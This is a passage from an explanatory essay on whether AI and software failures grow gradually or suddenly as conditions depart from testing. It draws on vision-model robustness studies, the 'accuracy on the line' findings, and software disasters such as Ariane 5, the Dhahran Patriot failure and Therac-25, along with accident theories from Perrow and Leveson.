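Compression made almost no difference at any level. Pixelation had little effect until the strongest level. That could mean a threshold or a steep curve, but three levels are too few to tell which, and nobody has shown that they are equally spaced. Glass blur did more damage at its mildest level than at stronger ones.

How bad a picture looks to a person was also a poor guide to how far the models' scores fell. Across the nine models, severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered them by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 distortions caused at full strength. Saxena and colleagues suggest an explanation, which they have not tested directly. Most of these models process a picture as a grid of small patches, and warping or glass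 blur rearranges the details within each patch, whereas darkening leaves them in place.

This is a problem for Lohn's levels. A certifier who sorted pictures by eye would probably class a very dark one as far from the tested conditions and a slightly blurred one as close to them, which would be the wrong order for these models. Performance may well decline smoothly along many scales, but developers still have to find out which scales matter.

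The choice of test can hide a decline too. Removing the pictures lowered average accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where the models could answer many questions from the text alone or by guessing. A model that hardly uses the picture loses little accuracy when the picture is degraded, and that small drop is easy to mistake for robustness.

A more capable model's score can therefore fall further. On MMMU-Pro, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 35.2% when it answered directly, and a version that reasons before answering scored 50.0%. Under strong upsampling, they scored about 26% and 27%, so the reasoning version lost nearly all of its advantage.

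Accuracy can even rise while a model gets less reliable. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models under 19 image distortions at five strengths and measured the probability each model gave to every answer option. Mild distortions sometimes improved accuracy but made these probabilities worse. Some models grew more confident in wrong answers, and others still chose the right answer but with less confidence. The researchers chose pictures on which distortion changes the models' predictions, so their results do not show how common this is in ordinary use.

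Suppose the probability of the correct option falls from 90% to 40%, with 20% on each of three wrong options. The model still gets full marks because the correct option is still the most probable. If its probability drops a little further and a wrong option overtakes it, the score for that question falls from one to zero. A sudden fall in accuracy can therefore come from a gradual change inside the model, and a developer who tracks the probabilities may be able to predict the fall.

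Accuracy also counts every error equally, whether a car's software mistakes a van for a lorry or a child for a shadow. Neither Lohn nor Saxena and colleagues weighted errors by the harm they could cause, so their curves are only indirect evidence about harm.

### Accuracy on the line

Developers would like to predict how well a model will do somewhere new before they release it there. Classical learning theory offers only a loose limit:

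|familiar accuracy − new accuracy| ≤ *D*

Here *D* is a distance between the familiar data and the new data. One common choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probability in the familiar data and its probability in the new data. If *D* is 0.3, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data could score anything from 60% to 100% on the new data. If the two kinds of data never overlap, as when every picture from a new scanner is recognisably different from every old one, *D* is 1 and the limit allows any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

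Real models turned out to be much more predictable than this. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on familiar data and on new data, and plotted one result against the other. In many cases the models fell almost exactly on a line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + *b*

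Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Φ used for fragility curves, so it turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the new data but are the same for all the models on the line.

The researchers measured the fit with R², which is 1 when every point falls on the line. R² was 0.996 for 219 models on a freshly collected set of ImageNet-style photographs, 0.990 for 790 models on small pictures with artificial fog, and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along the same line. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations, with an R² of 0.881 for models with earlier training on ImageNet and 0.536 for those without.

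A developer who has tested other models in a new setting can therefore predict how the next one will do there. But the line compares many models in one setting. It doesn't show how one model's performance changes as settings get worse, and it doesn't give *a* and *b* for a setting where no models have been tested. So it is better evidence that performance is predictable than that it declines gradually.

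The line also shows how a small fall in accuracy can mean a large rise in errors. With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0, it gives:

| Errors on familiar data | Errors on new data | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 1.9 times |
| 5% | 12.5% | 2.5 times |
| 1% | 5.2% | 5.2 times |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 times |

The model that makes the fewest errors on familiar data also makes the fewest on new data, but its error rate grows by the largest factor. A company that planned its staffing around one error in every 1,000 cases would have to handle fifteen.

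Miller and colleagues also found a simple mathematical case in which a line like this must appear. Each example is a list of *n* measurements, and the examples form two round clouds, one for each class. In the new data, the distance between the clouds' centres is α times as large, the spread of each cloud is γ times as large, and the centres are also shifted in a random direction. For any classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary, the two accuracies lie close to a line with slope α/γ, and their likely distance from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. This happens because, when *n* is large, a random shift is almost certain to be nearly parallel to the boundary, so it moves few examples across it.

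The proof assumes that the direction of the push does not depend on the models. Someone who knows the models can choose the worst direction, as attackers do with adversarial examples, and the line can then disappear.

### Where the line breaks

The original experiments included exceptions. One task was to find tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. Models that were about 95% accurate on images from hospitals in the training data ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, to 95% on images from the new one. The new hospital stained and photographed its tissue differently, but Miller and colleagues could not fully explain the spread.

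They had more success with random noise. When they added the same amount of independent noise to every part of a picture, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the natural variation between pictures, R² rose to 0.93. This fits their mathematical case, in which the linear relationship can fail if the new data vary in a different pattern from the old.

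In other cases, models that do better in familiar conditions do worse in new ones. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in real-world data in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. On such data, a developer who followed the usual practice of keeping the model with the best score in familiar conditions would discard the models best suited to the new ones.

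*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that errors in the data and features irrelevant to the right answer can together be enough to cause this. If someone labels a few photographs of dogs as cats, a model can learn those labels only by using irrelevant details, such as a red sofa in the background. Relying on these details may do little damage on familiar photographs, but elsewhere they appear in different combinations and mislead the model.

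A related cause is a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that helps a model find the right answer but may not hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to label any animal on grass a cow because its training images show cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line appears so often partly because the usual tests leave out such cases. If the new photographs come from another country but still show cows on grass, the shortcut keeps working and accuracy holds up. Only a test with cows on sand would reveal the problem. If the researchers are right, developers should not expect the same regularity wherever a shortcut stops working.

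Averages can conceal the same failure. A fall in average accuracy from 95% to 93% in a new town could mean slightly worse service for every user, or a drop from 95% to 45% for 4% of users and no change for the rest. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined standard sets of new data on which models that were more accurate on familiar data also tended to be more accurate overall. Within those sets, they found groups of similar examples for which this pattern did not hold.

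Some of the best models for diagnosing illness from chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, according to *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, an article from MIT's LIDS laboratory. The models' average accuracy at the second hospital was still high.

Even when a shortcut fails completely on individual cases, average accuracy may decline gradually. *SpurAudio* (2026) tested systems that learn to recognise a type of sound from only one or five examples. In the easiest version, the background noise gave no misleading clues. In a harder version, a recording could share its background with examples of a different sound, and in the hardest this happened as often as possible. Accuracy fell at each step. This could be a mixture effect, as in the earlier example of 10,000 daily decisions, where errors rose in a straight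 line because the share of difficult cases grew while the two error rates stayed the same.

Developers can sometimes check whether the line holds without knowing the correct answers in the new setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer. Where accuracy followed a strong line, agreement followed nearly the same one, so a developer could estimate *a* and *b* from agreement alone. Agreement followed only a weak line where accuracy did, so developers can treat a weak agreement line as a warning.

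Methods for predicting a model's performance on new data are least reliable where they would be most useful. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared them and found that they failed on groups defined by strong spurious correlations (cows on sand would be one such group). They did much better on ordinary categories of pictures without these correlations. Across seven categories, the average rank correlation, which is 1 when a method puts every case in the right order, was between 0.64 and 0.79.

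### What networks do with very unfamiliar inputs

Researchers long assumed that neural networks behave erratically on inputs far from their training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that they often drift towards a single constant prediction instead. This tends to be close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input at all, which the researchers call the optimal constant solution:

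*f*\* = the constant *f* that minimises (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*, *y*ᵢ)

Here *y*ᵢ is the correct answer to the *i*th of *N* training examples, and *L* is the training penalty for predicting *f* when the answer is *y*ᵢ. For a typical classifier, the best constant prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data. A network trained on equal numbers of pictures from ten classes will tend to give each class a probability near 10% when a picture is very different from those it was trained on.

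The researchers measured how strange the inputs were by training a second, simpler model to tell them apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant this model did no better than chance, and 1 meant it could always tell them apart. As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the constant. This held across eight datasets, including one of product reviews, and for several network designs.

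Each layer of a neural network multiplies the signal from the previous layer by learned weights and then usually adds fixed numbers called biases. Training tunes the weights to the patterns in familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases mostly determine the output. In the networks the researchers examined, the biases alone produced something close to the optimal constant solution.

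The networks' predictions move steadily towards a known constant value as inputs become stranger, which supports the gradual view. This also suggests that the error rate gets no worse than that of a model that ignores its input. But the researchers found exceptions, including adversarial examples, and could not say in general when this shift occurs. They studied networks that choose a class or estimate a number, and it is less clear what a constant prediction would mean for a chatbot that writes whole paragraphs.

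Whether the constant is safe depends on what the developer trained the network to predict. In one experiment, a system earned 1 point for naming the right class out of ten, lost 4 for a wrong one and got 0 for declining to answer. The researchers trained a network to predict the points for each choice. Averaged over the training data, naming any particular class earns

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points

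which is worse than the 0 for declining. As the pictures became noisier, the network's predictions approached these averages and it declined more and more often. An ordinary classifier, which the researchers had trained only to name the right class, almost never declined, and it scored much worse on strange pictures.

The default can also be dangerous. Suppose 1% of the scans used to train a cancer-screening program show cancer. If the program predicts the probability of cancer, its default prediction is 1%, so it may report a low risk for any scan it cannot interpret. Training it to predict the points each decision would earn could fix this. Suppose the program earns 1 point for clearing a healthy patient, loses 200 for clearing a patient with cancer, and gets 0 for referring the scan to a doctor. Clearing everyone would then average 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01 points, so the program would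 tend to refer scans it cannot interpret. But if the developer had set the penalty for a missed cancer at 50 points, the average would be +0.49, and the program would tend to clear them.

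## The view that distance from the tests says little about software

The smooth curves in machine-learning experiments are averages over hundreds or thousands of inputs. Many software engineers worry more about the single input on which a program fails. In their view, a program contains a number of design faults, each with its own trigger, so an ordinary input can set one off even when a very strange input does not.

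### Continuous functions and programs

In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. He believed nobody could write trustworthy software for it. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) traced part of the problem to mathematics.

Continuous functions describe most traditional engineering products, at least within their normal operating range, so a small change in the input causes a small change in the output. If a beam sags 10 mm under one tonne and 20 mm under two, an engineer can be confident that it will sag between 10 and 20 mm under 1.5 tonnes.

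Digital systems jump from one state to another. Early ones had so few states that engineers could test them all. A computer chip has far too many for that, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Software has even more states and little repetition. The functions that describe it are also not continuous, so good results at two test points don't guarantee good results at the points between them.

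*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) compares two short programs with almost identical code, one in the language OCaml and one in Haskell. Both calculate the factorial of *n*, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. For *n* = 30, the Haskell program gives the right answer, a 33-digit number, and the OCaml program gives 458,793,068,007,522,304, which is far too small.

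OCaml normally stores a whole number in a fixed space that holds values up to about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. The factorial of 20 is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ and fits, but the factorial of 21 is about 5.1 × 10¹⁹ and is too large. A factorial program that uses these numbers is therefore right up to 20 and wrong from 21 onwards. A tester who tried 5, 10, 15 and 20 would see only correct answers. For 30, the program shows no error message, and its wrong answer looks like any other large number.

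Continuity alone would not be enough to rule out surprises, because a continuous function can still rise and fall steeply between two tests. Engineers also need a limit on its steepness:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*a*)| ≤ *K* × |*x* − *a*|

Here *a* is a tested input, *x* is an untested one, and *K* is the most the output can change per unit of input. If *K* is 2 and the tests are one unit apart, every input between them is within half a unit of a test, so its output is within 1 of that test's output.

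Some software allows this kind of reasoning. Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) combined tests with an analysis of the code for functions that are continuous and monotonic, so the output never changes direction as the input increases. If a rising function gives 3 at one test point and 4 at the next, every output between them lies between 3 and 4. But testers have to establish this property for each program, whereas for a beam it usually follows from physics.

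Parnas considered two remedies. Programmers can divide software into small modules and analyse each one completely, but people still struggle to foresee all the ways the modules interact. Programmers can also use mathematical logic to prove that a program is correct, but in 1985 the proofs were too complex for all but small programs. In practice, he wrote, large military systems became reliable because programmers corrected them in the field, sometimes flying out to navy ships by helicopter. Programmers could not correct a missile defence system this way, because its first realistic test would be the war it was built for.

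### Random and systematic failure

Pumps wear out. Engineers call these failures random, and can predict their rate by running a thousand pumps and recording how often they break. Spare pumps help because two pumps rarely wear out at the same time.

Software fails because of design faults, not wear. These failures are systematic, meaning they recur whenever the same triggering conditions do. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, an identical backup fails on the same 1%. Under ISO 26262, a car safety standard that Khlaaf cites, only a change to the design, the documentation or something similar can eliminate the cause of such a failure.

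Khlaaf uses this distinction to criticise AI researchers who borrow safety methods from hardware. In one such method, failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail and the consequences. It works well for parts with known failure rates. But nobody can measure such a rate for a design fault in software, and engineers looking for broken parts can miss accidents in which every part works as designed. Khlaaf thinks the method suits machine-learning models even less well because they are so large and can behave differently from run to run. She recommends starting instead from the hazards the whole system could create.

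Safety standards for software also mostly avoid failure rates. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to check a program more thoroughly if its failure would have more severe consequences. It gives no guidance on predicting software failure rates because its drafters did not trust the available methods. The US military's MIL-STD-882E likewise ranks software by the severity of a possible accident and by how much control the software has over the hazard. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no statistical method can establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, even when the system includes separately written backups.

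But systematic failures can still occur at a predictable rate. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, point out that a program may always respond in the same way to the same inputs while the inputs themselves arrive at random. If conditions trigger the first fault once every *a*₁ hours on average, the second once every *a*₂ hours, and so on, the overall failure rate is approximately

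λ = 1/*a*₁ + 1/*a*₂ + 1/*a*₃ + …

This holds only if the faults are rare and independent of each other, the operators restart the program after a failure, and neither the program nor the pattern of use changes.

Suppose a program has three faults, which ordinary use triggers once every 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 hours. The failure rate is 0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.0002 = 0.0017 an hour, or one failure every 588 hours. Now suppose a new group of customers triggers the rarest fault every 50 hours. The rate rises to 0.0215 an hour, or one failure every 47 hours. These customers might differ from the old ones in only one habit, while another group might differ in many ways and still trigger all three faults as rarely as before.

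One of Schäbe and Braband's examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults appeared only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. Schäbe and Braband estimate, from rough assumptions, that the machines had given about 50,000 treatments before the first overdose. The danger from this fault grew as operators became more familiar with the machine, and few people would call that a move away from normal conditions.

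### Separately written programs

If identical backups fail together, one solution is to have different people write each backup. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams work separately from the same requirements, and the system uses the answer that most of their programs give. The method is fully effective only if the programs fail independently.

In the 1980s, for *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from all 27 programs. They then ran every program on one million inputs drawn from a realistic operational profile.

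Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in 1,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 130 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level, but cautioned that they had tested only one problem.

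Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) note in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* that programmers with similar training or the same reference materials tend to misread a requirement in the same way. A gap or ambiguity in the requirements can mislead them all, and some inputs are harder to handle than others. Language models may share faults for similar reasons, since their developers train them on much of the same code.

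Separate versions can still be useful. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, they both fail on one input in a million. If half of each program's failures coincide with the other's, they both fail on one in 2,000. That is 500 times as often as if the failures were independent, but a system that can tell which answer is right when the two disagree would still fail half as often as a single program.

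### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 flew for the first time. Less than a minute after its main engine ignited, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software from an earlier rocket, Ariane 4.

Two identical units measured the rocket's movements, one active and the other a backup. Part of their software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

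The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a format that holds whole numbers only up to 32,767. Ariane 4's flight path kept the number below this limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 37 seconds after ignition the number became too large to convert.

The backup unit detected the error and shut down, as its specification required. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. It sent a diagnostic message, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart.

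Shutting down a faulty unit makes sense after a random hardware failure, since the backup is probably still working. Here the hardware in both units was working, and the design fault shut both down. Earlier in the programme, engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but they protected only four. They left out the other three, including the one that later caused the failure, because they wanted to limit the computer's workload and believed that these variables were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

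The supplier had tested the units rigorously, even in environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5. But nobody had tested them on Ariane 5's flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the specification. Engineers simulated whole flights using a software model in place of the real units. After the accident, investigators ran the actual software with data from the flight, and it failed in the same way.

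The harm rose abruptly, since a value of 32,767 was harmless and a slightly higher one destroyed the rocket. To find the danger, the engineers needed to compare one particular variable with its limit. A general measure of how unfamiliar the flight was would not have revealed it. If the alignment function had stopped at lift-off, the same flight path would have caused no trouble. Schäbe and Braband add that the changed flight path would have invalidated any safety argument based on the software's use in Ariane 4.

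### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government, investigated the software and reported its findings in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

After its radar detected a possible missile, the Patriot's computer predicted where the missile would appear next and looked only within a limited region, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the time, which an internal clock counted in tenths of a second. The computer converted this count to seconds with only 24 binary digits of precision. One tenth has no exact binary form, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second for every tick. The error grew in proportion to the time since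 the last restart, and the range gate moved further from the missile.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot tracked a missile best when the missile was in the centre of the gate. The clock error grew steadily and shifted the gate, but tracking failed completely once the shift reached 50%, after about 20 hours, because the missile was then outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

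The Patriot's designers had expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours and to track aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 mph. A Scud flies at about 3,750 mph. The shift is proportional to both the running time and the target's speed, so the effects of the two changes multiplied. Tracking a Scud after 100 hours gives a shift 25 × 2.5 = 62.5 times as large as tracking a 1,500 mph aircraft after four hours.

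Unlike the Ariane engineers, the US Army had a direct warning. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. The shift grows steadily with running time, so the Army could have calculated that it would reach 50% after 20 hours. Army officials wrote a correction but did not work out how long a Patriot could safely run, because they assumed that other users did not run theirs for eight hours or more. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

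Dhahran is therefore a counterexample to the strongest form of the software engineers' view, because the distance from expected use, measured in hours, predicted the failure well. On Ariane 5 too, the dangerous variable grew steadily before it reached its limit, but the units sent correct flight data until they shut down. Engineers could have seen the variable approach its limit if they had tracked it, but the flight data alone would have given them no warning.

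### Where neural networks fit

Most neural networks compute continuous functions, because each layer is continuous and a chain of continuous steps is also continuous. Parnas's statement that programs are not continuous therefore does not apply directly to the network itself, apart from tiny rounding errors.

However, a network can be extremely steep. If each of 20 layers can double the difference between two inputs, the whole network could in principle magnify it about a million times. Researchers can calculate an upper limit on a network's steepness, the *K* in the earlier formula, but for large networks this limit is usually too high to be useful.

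Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error, show that this steepness matters in practice. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed a photograph of a panda so little that people could not see the difference. An image classifier labeled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

They explained this with a calculation. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a model produces a score by multiplying each number by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results, and someone raises or lowers every number by 0.007. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the score moves by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 10.5. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically moves by only about 0.03. Both altered pictures are equally far from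 the original, but the score moves nearly 400 times as much when the changes all push it the same way. This helps explain why networks can decline gradually under random noise but fail suddenly under a deliberate change.

A network's output also usually passes through a discrete choice, so a gradual change in the probabilities can produce a sudden change of answer, as with the multiple-choice questions about distorted pictures. For example, a language model that always takes the most probable next word can switch suddenly from "yes" to "no". If it chooses at random according to the probabilities, the chance of each answer changes gradually, but each user still receives one or the other.

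A small change in the input should sometimes change the output a lot. Adding the word "not" to a doctor's instruction barely changes the text but reverses its meaning. A model that responded only slightly to small changes in wording would get such cases wrong.

Parnas's point about two tests therefore holds only in a weaker form. Results on a large random sample can predict a network's average error rate on similar inputs, but good answers to two questions do not guarantee a good answer to one that seems to lie between them. His remarks about chips also apply only partly. A network's layers repeat the same simple operations, as a chip repeats its circuits, but the learned weights differ throughout, so engineers cannot understand the whole network by testing one layer. When a network triggers a payment or runs a command, it does so through ordinary software, and his original argument applies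 fully to that software.

### When distance is informative

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give the general form of the software engineers' view in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of catastrophic risks. They write that there is "no general monotonic relationship" between an unspecified distance from the training conditions and the risk of catastrophe, so a larger change in conditions does not always mean a larger risk. They argue that the risk depends on which features change, which behaviours matter for safety and how robust the system is. A change confined to rare but important cases can be dangerous even if average performance stays the same.

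They present no data, but a claim this general needs only one counterexample to the opposite view, such as the car that makes errors in light fog but stops safely in thick fog. Because the claim includes the word "unspecified", it does not rule out a regular relationship for a particular system and a well-chosen measure, such as the hours since a Patriot's last restart.

Failures also often cluster, which gives engineers a reason to pay attention to distance. The OCaml program fails for every number above 20, the Ariane software for every value above its limit, and the Patriot for every Scud after about 20 hours of running. Programs often treat whole ranges of inputs alike, so a fault in the code for one range can affect all of it. Ammann and Knight examined faults in the programs from Knight and Leveson's experiment and found that the failing inputs formed regions. In 1988 they proposed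 that a program that fails should retry with a slightly altered input, which may lie outside the region.

If failures cluster, testers can find more of them by spreading out their tests. Suppose a program accepts any number from 0 to 100 and fails on every number in one stretch 5 units long. Twenty tests spaced 5 units apart will find the stretch wherever it is. Twenty tests chosen at random have a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of missing it.

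This advantage shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows. Covering ten such inputs with the same spacing would take 20¹⁰ tests, or about 10 trillion. Some faults also occur only at isolated values. In a second Therac-25 fault, a counter returned to zero on every 256th step, which caused the software to skip a safety check. The steps just before and after worked normally, so testing nearby values would not have revealed the fault.

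A neural network's failures may cluster around a misleading clue. If a model relies on grass to recognise cows, it may fail on many pictures of cows on sand, even ones that look quite different in colour, lighting and camera angle. A tester who has found one such failure should look for more cows on sand. Brightening or blurring the original picture would produce images closer to it pixel by pixel, but they would reveal much less about where else the model fails.

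## The view that harm depends on what the system can do and is connected to

A classifier that mislabels a cow on sand does no harm while its answers stay on a researcher's screen. If the same classifier controls a farm gate, the mistake may let an animal onto a road. People who hold this view therefore pay most attention to the equipment, staff and other software around a model, which they argue affect the size of the harm more than the model's error rate does.

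The four factors of harm provide a good argument for this view. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so a system that errs on 1% of familiar inputs can err at most 100 times as often, however unfamiliar its inputs become. The number of uses and the loss per uncaught error have no such limit. A bad film recommendation might waste £5, while a wrong command at a chemical plant might cost £500 million, which is 100 million times as much.

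The harm an error causes also depends on what the system can do. Suppose a company uses a model to pay its suppliers. A weak model that cannot complete the bank's form leaves the bills unpaid, and a supplier complains. A more capable model completes the form and sends the money, even when it has misread an account number. The second model may make fewer errors, but each one costs more. The company may also raise the model's spending limit because it did well in tests.

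The error rate still matters, because halving it halves the harm if the other factors stay the same. But a payment system has the same connections on an unusual day as on an ordinary one, so the view also needs a reason why harm would grow when conditions change. Two theories of accidents offer explanations.

### Small faults in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators believed the valve had closed because its light had gone out, but the light only showed whether the valve was being signaled to open. Other instruments led them to think the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

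In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents like this one, in which several small faults combine, will eventually happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex when its parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled when one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a lecturer who falls ill can give the lecture next week. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so faults can combine unexpectedly and the operators have little time to work out what is happening.

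Perrow doubted that better management could solve this, because complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow a central plan immediately. Extra alarms and backups can help, but they also add parts that may interact with the rest of the system.

The main objection is that nobody can reliably measure complexity or coupling in advance. After a disaster, an analyst can nearly always find some hidden interaction. If a plant runs safely for 40 years, a follower of Perrow can say that its accident has not happened yet. Researchers who studied air traffic control and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, which seem complex and tightly coupled, found remarkably few serious accidents and credited training and constant checking. Perrow's theory can suggest where to look for trouble, but it does not predict how much harm will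 occur.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, who had tested with John Knight whether separately written programs fail independently, later proposed treating safety as a problem of control. In her account, every system has safety constraints, such as the rule that two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track, and an accident happens when nothing enforces them.

Control works through a loop in which a controller (a person or a program) issues commands, equipment carries them out, and sensors report the results. The controller also relies on a model of the situation, such as a signaller's map of where the trains are. If the map is wrong, the signaller can follow every rule and still cause a collision.

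*When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* (Santoro, 2026) describes a case that fits this view. In February 2026, a US missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 165 people. A preliminary military investigation attributed the strike to a database entry, at least a decade out of date, that listed the school as a military site. Santoro argues that a person using the database would have reached the same conclusion as a machine. More accurate targeting software would therefore not have prevented the strike, but checking the database for errors might have.

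Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops and ask when it would be unsafe for the controller to give a command, fail to give it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon. Finally, they work out what could cause the controller to do each of these things.

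Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They point out that an AI system can be the controller or the thing people are trying to control, and that it can create a hazard while operating exactly as its developers trained it. They also describe how a control system can degrade gradually until people lose control of it. For example, a hospital might reduce its checks on a program a little each year and see no effect until a bad week, when the harm comes suddenly.

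Barrett and colleagues cover only a simple kind of loop. They leave out systems with several AI agents and systems with no single controller, and they say it is an open question whether the method would work for AI that far exceeds human ability.

A more general objection to Leveson's approach is that it gives no probabilities. An analyst may find 200 ways to lose control without being able to tell which are likely, or how much extra load would make a safe arrangement unsafe. Her supporters can answer that invented probabilities would be worse than none, much as Khlaaf argued about design faults. But a manager with a limited budget still has to choose which of the 200 to address.

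### Many copies, one condition

Neither theory gives the size of an accident, so it helps to look at particular mechanisms. The simplest is a common-cause failure among identical copies of a program.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless cars, and each breaks down on one day in 1,000. If the cars fail independently, about one breaks down each day. If they all fail together, the company will typically have no breakdowns for years and then 1,000 in one day. The long-run average is one a day in both cases.

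If the cars share a recovery crew that clears 20 an hour, however, breaking down together causes far more harm. A car that breaks down alone blocks the road for three minutes, so 1,000 separate breakdowns block roads for a total of 50 hours. If all 1,000 cars stop at once, the last one waits 50 hours and the total is about 25,000 hours, which is 500 times as much obstruction from the same number of breakdowns. Taleb and Douady's result about convex harm applies here, because bunching the breakdowns raises the average loss without changing the average number of breakdowns.

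On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in the Chinese city of Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) describes minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway, though police reported no injuries. A suspected system failure had triggered the cars' safety stops. Stopping is usually sensible for one malfunctioning car, but it can block a city's roads when 100 cars do it.

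A much larger case involved ordinary software. CrowdStrike, a security company, sells a program called Falcon that watches Windows computers for signs of attack. The company regularly sends Falcon small files describing new things to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files crashed the computers that received it.

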